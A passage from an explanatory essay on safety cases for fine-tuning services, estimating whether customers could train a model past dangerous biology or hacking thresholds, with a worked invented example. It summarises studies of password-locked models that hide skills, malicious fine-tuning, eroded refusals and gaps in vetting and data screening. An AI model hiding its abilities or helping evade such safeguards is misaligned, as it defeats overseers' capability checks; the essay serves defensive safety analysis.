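4. The highest score from fine-tuning, plus a safety margin, is below the threshold.
5. The developer renews the estimate as training methods improve.

If all five are true, customers probably can't train the model past the threshold. The main part of the method is the malicious fine-tuning that Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss.

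Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but suggest that later work could give each one a probability. This would make a long argument look less secure. For example, if a developer was 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises were independent, it would be only about 59% sure that all five were true.

### Identifying the strongest customer

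A developer can't know every customer's budget, skill and data, and it has a commercial reason to assume a weak customer. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' 2025 template has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. That may describe a lone attacker with a chatbot, but not a drug company with decades of experimental records. Spending also accumulates, because a customer can run several fine-tuning jobs in a row or start from a model someone else has already improved.

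The provider of a closed model can cap what each organisation spends across all its fine-tuning jobs, instead of guessing how much customers will spend. It can then run its own tests at that level of spending. Microsoft's $5,000 pause is not a cap of this kind. The provider can also see from its records how much its largest customers have spent so far.

A customer's training data is harder to cap than its spending. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder someone trying to make an open model dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can't cap anything, so it has to plan for a customer who could almost build a comparable model from scratch.

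### Matching the customer's training

This is probably the hardest premise to defend. A developer usually has better methods and more computing power than its customers, but a customer may have better data.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well fine-tuning brings out a skill that a model is known to have. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden skill came back. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

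Very little training was enough when the example answers were good. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often recovered skill in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password, so a developer may not need to guess exactly what a customer will train on.

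The results were much worse with poor examples from a weaker model. The locked models often stayed well below their full ability, however many of these examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this finding weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a grader but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and finding mistakes. It did worse at mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were so bad that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

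A developer can miss a skill in its model simply because it has no good examples of that skill to train on. A customer might then bring out the skill at almost no cost by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen solutions from its own experts.

The experiments tested skills the models already had, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that they don't cover large training runs that teach new ones. They therefore provide fairly good evidence about eliciting existing skills, but almost none about acquiring new ones. Artificially hidden skills may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small side experiment, models trained from the start to hide a skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models trained to hide it later.

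Goemans and colleagues propose handling the data problem by setting cautious thresholds. This helps, but the developer still needs to estimate roughly how much a customer's data could add to the model's skill. It could do this by paying experts to write training examples, or by asking a few biology and security companies to let it train on their records. With customers' consent, it could also run its skill tests on models they have already fine-tuned.

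The developer could also train the model on tasks from the same source as its test, while keeping the test questions out of the training data. Few customers would have practice material that close to the test, so the resulting score should be a cautious estimate of what customers could achieve. A customer with an unusual archive of training data could still exceed it, so the margin has to cover that possibility.

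### Choosing tests that track harm

A threshold based on written tests may overstate the danger, because novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from models that did well on such tests. An average over many tasks can understate the danger by hiding a large gain in one of them, as it would for the small model that learned to take over Linux machines.

Fine-tuning on test-like questions can also raise a model's score without making it more useful to an attacker. A developer that has given itself the unfair advantage described above may therefore get a score that overstates the risk. This is safer than understating it, but could lead the developer to restrict a harmless service.

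Weak grading can also distort the result. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted mistakes in written chemistry answers to test two grading methods. Counting technical keywords caught only 10.5% of the mistakes, while comparing each part of an answer with a reference caught 50.9%. A developer who grades by keywords could mistake a more technical writing style for better chemistry.

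Goemans and colleagues also recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks, because developers may be tempted to choose ones their model does badly on. They want thresholds based on how real people score, though volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

A developer's tests can be inexact as long as they mostly err on the side of caution. The developer could set a separate threshold for each critical step of an attack, and treat the model as dangerous if fine-tuning takes it past any one of them. This would produce some false alarms, but it would catch a model that has become skilled at only one step, which an average score across steps would miss.

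### A worked estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer's model scores 40 on a hacking test, and the threshold is 60. The developer fine-tunes the model at two budgets and gains 4 points for $5,000 and 8 points for $50,000. If every tenfold increase in spending adds another 4 points, then

score = 44 + 4 × log₁₀(budget / $5,000)

A customer with $500,000 would reach a score of 52, and one with $5 million would reach 56. Adding a 5-point safety margin raises these to 57 and 61, so the safety case holds for the $500,000 customer but fails for the $5 million one. It stops holding at a budget of about $2.8 million, where the score before the margin reaches 55.

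The verdict depends heavily on the trend, and two measurements can't establish one. Three different trends would exactly fit a rise from 4 points to 8. Each tenfold increase could add 4 points, double the gain, or add half as much as the previous one, so that the gains level off.

| Trend | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step adds 4 points | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
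| Each step doubles the gain | 44 | 48 | 56 | 72 |
| Each step adds half as much as the last | 44 | 48 | 50 | 51 |

If the gain doubles, the case already fails at $500,000, because 56 plus the margin is 61. If the gains level off, the case holds at both budgets.

A small measurement error can also change the conclusion. Suppose the true gain at $50,000 was 10 points, not 8. Each step would then add 6 points, and the $500,000 customer would reach 56, which is again too high, instead of 52. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 48% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a two-point error would be common. Using the same questions before and after training, with several attempts at each, would reduce the error.

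The best remedy is to do a single training run at $500,000. The three trends predict scores of 52, 56 and 50 at that budget, so the result would help to show which is right. If the provider also capped its customers' spending at $500,000, it wouldn't need to extrapolate.

The number of customers also matters, because a margin that seems large enough for a typical customer can be far too small for the best of 50. Suppose customers who spend $500,000 get different results because their data and skill differ, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 4. Each customer then has about a 2.3% chance of reaching 60, and the chance that at least one of 50 customers does so is about 68%.

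### Setting the margin with compute-equivalent gain

The 5-point margin in the example is arbitrary. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a way to base it on what happened to other models. They convert an improvement into its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to reach the same score without it. If a model trained with an amount of computing C matches, after the improvement, an ordinary model trained with C′, then

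compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

They estimated this for techniques that developers apply after the original training, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Most had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Three of their examples resemble what a customer might do:

- Training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations had a gain of about 10.
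- Training a model on programming puzzles that language models had written and solved had a gain of more than 22, for about 0.04% of the original computing.
- Training a model on carefully cleaned science and mathematics papers had a gain of about 5 on easier tests and more than 67 on the hardest ones.

To turn a gain into points, the developer needs to know how its test scores rise with training compute. Suppose, in the invented example, that ten times as much original training adds 10 points. Then

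added points = 10 × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain)

A gain of 5 would add 7 points, a gain of 20 would add 13, and a gain of 67 would add 18, taking the model from 40 to 47, 53 and 58 respectively, all below the threshold of 60. But Davidson and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results on one mathematics test and got a gain of 1,700, which would add 32 points and take the model to 72. The developer could therefore place the model above or below the threshold by choosing which earlier result to use.

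They warn that some of the very high estimates are implausible, since a huge gain may only mean that extra training compute hardly improves scores on that test. They also relied on published papers, and researchers tend to publish their successes. Some of the models they compared differed in more than the technique being measured. Gains can change with model size, and multiplying the gains from several techniques would probably overstate their combined effect. Developers have also built more of this training into their models since 2023, which may leave less for a customer to add.

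Compute-equivalent gain is more useful as a check on the developer's effort. The $50,000 run added 8 points, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 6 and is in the usual range. If the run had added only 1 point, the gain would have been about 1.3. The developer should then ask whether the model had so little room to improve or whether the developer had fine-tuned it poorly.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers keep a "safety buffer" by adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of its attempts, and treating a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

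### Renewing the estimate

A margin shrinks as people find better ways to train the same model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms were together equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute each year, or more than thirtyfold when improvements made after training are included. Those later improvements therefore contributed roughly a factor of three a year. In the invented example, a factor of three corresponds to 4.8 points, so a year of such progress would use up almost all of the 5-point margin.

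Feakins describes a safety case as something a developer maintains from the start of development until it retires the system. Getting a company to act on bad news is difficult because, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model. They propose that companies write down in advance how they will revise the case and how they will take the model offline in an emergency.

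A fine-tuning provider could give each estimate an expiry date, after which the service accepts no new jobs until the developer has repeated the tests. The service would then stop by default, which is safer than relying on someone to stop it. The provider can also withdraw the models it hosts for customers.

A developer can't do any of this for a model that people have downloaded, so the original safety margin has to cover all later progress in fine-tuning. Companies say little about how they would set such a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25% on how it accounts for improvements after training, and called for details of the forecasts behind its safety buffer.

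### When the inability argument fails

If the estimate crosses the threshold, the developer can add safeguards to the service, argue that customers could get the same skill elsewhere, or offer only weaker models for fine-tuning.

Safeguards are the only one of these that can make a dangerous model safer to offer. The provider can vet customers, screen their training data and monitor how they use the finished model. To fit fine-tuning into Clymer and colleagues' 2025 template, the developer should let its red team fine-tune the model and count training time as part of the time needed to evade the safeguards. It should also replace the chance of success using the helpful-only model with the chance using the most dangerous fine-tuned version.

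Each of these safeguards has gaps. Vetting can miss a dishonest employee at a legitimate company. Monitoring ends if the customer can download the weights. Screening can miss deliberately disguised training data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting it as an unsolved problem. Customers also don't need to disguise data that is useful for both harmless and harmful work.

Checks on the finished model are also hard to interpret. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety could change with the choice of test and grader. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automated graders could not judge reliably.

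*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence from OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Researchers used the service to train GPT-4o mini on two ordinary datasets, at about $17 and $38 a job. The trained models were on average safer than the original, though the results varied a lot, and according to the logs, OpenAI had run a safety evaluation. But these results concern harmful answers, not biological or hacking skill.

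The argument that customers could get the same skill elsewhere is sometimes correct. If an open model is just as dangerous after the same training, closing the service would achieve little. But the developer has to compare the two models fairly, giving both the same data, budget and tools. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and later tests found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks. The argument is therefore rarely valid for a developer's newest model but may be valid for the same model a year later.

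Even when it works, it shows only that the developer is adding little to a danger that may grow with every release.

Offering only older or smaller models is the simplest approach. In the invented example, a model that started at 25 instead of 40 would reach only 41 at $5 million if it followed the same trend. It might improve faster, though, because a weaker model has more to learn and can imitate stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights that, after training on mathematics and science papers, beat a general model with 540 billion weights on hard mathematics problems. The developer therefore has to measure the trend again for each model it offers. Some customers will also find the weaker models useless and switch to an open model that nobody monitors.

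For a closed model that is past a threshold, vetting and monitoring customers seem the best basis for a safety case, with spending caps to limit how much fine-tuning each customer can do. If the inability argument fails for an open-weight model, the developer can only rely on the comparison to other models or withhold the weights.

### Honest customers and accidental gains

Some customers may make a model dangerous without meaning to. A drug company might train one to work out why experiments fail, or a security company might train one to find flaws in its clients' software. Both companies would pass vetting, and their training data would pass a screen for harmful content.

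Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an open model trained only on harmless chemistry closed about 40% of its gap with an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. Nobody seems to know how common such effects are. Casper and colleagues list as open questions when harmless data can produce dangerous skill and how much data it takes.

The same training can also weaken refusals, even when the data is ordinary material from the customer's field. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that a provider doesn't usually repeat its most expensive safety training after a customer fine-tunes the model, so it relies on the refusals surviving. The customer could end up with a model that is both more skilled and more willing to help with something dangerous.

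This may do little harm while the model stays on the provider's servers and a few trusted scientists use it. The danger grows if someone steals the model, an employee misuses it, or the company publishes it, as the biology start-up does in METR's example. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public websites without repeating the original safety work. A later, unvetted user could therefore get the extra skill without knowing it was there.

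Customers could avoid some of these accidents if they knew what the developer had tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a component safety case, which covers the model as one part of a larger system. The customer could build on it when arguing that the whole system is safe. Developers don't currently provide component safety cases.

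For a fine-tuning service, such a document could state which kinds of training the developer's estimate covers. In the invented example, it might say that the estimate covers hacking practice costing up to $500,000 and that anything beyond that requires a new test. If the provider tested the model's skill before and after large fine-tuning jobs in biology or security, the provider could also tell the customer about any significant rise.

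If a customer's model crossed a threshold, the provider might not have to delete it. It could instead keep the weights on its own servers, limit access to named staff and forbid the customer to publish the model. An honest customer, such as a drug company, has good reason to accept these limits because it doesn't want to be the source of a dangerous model either.
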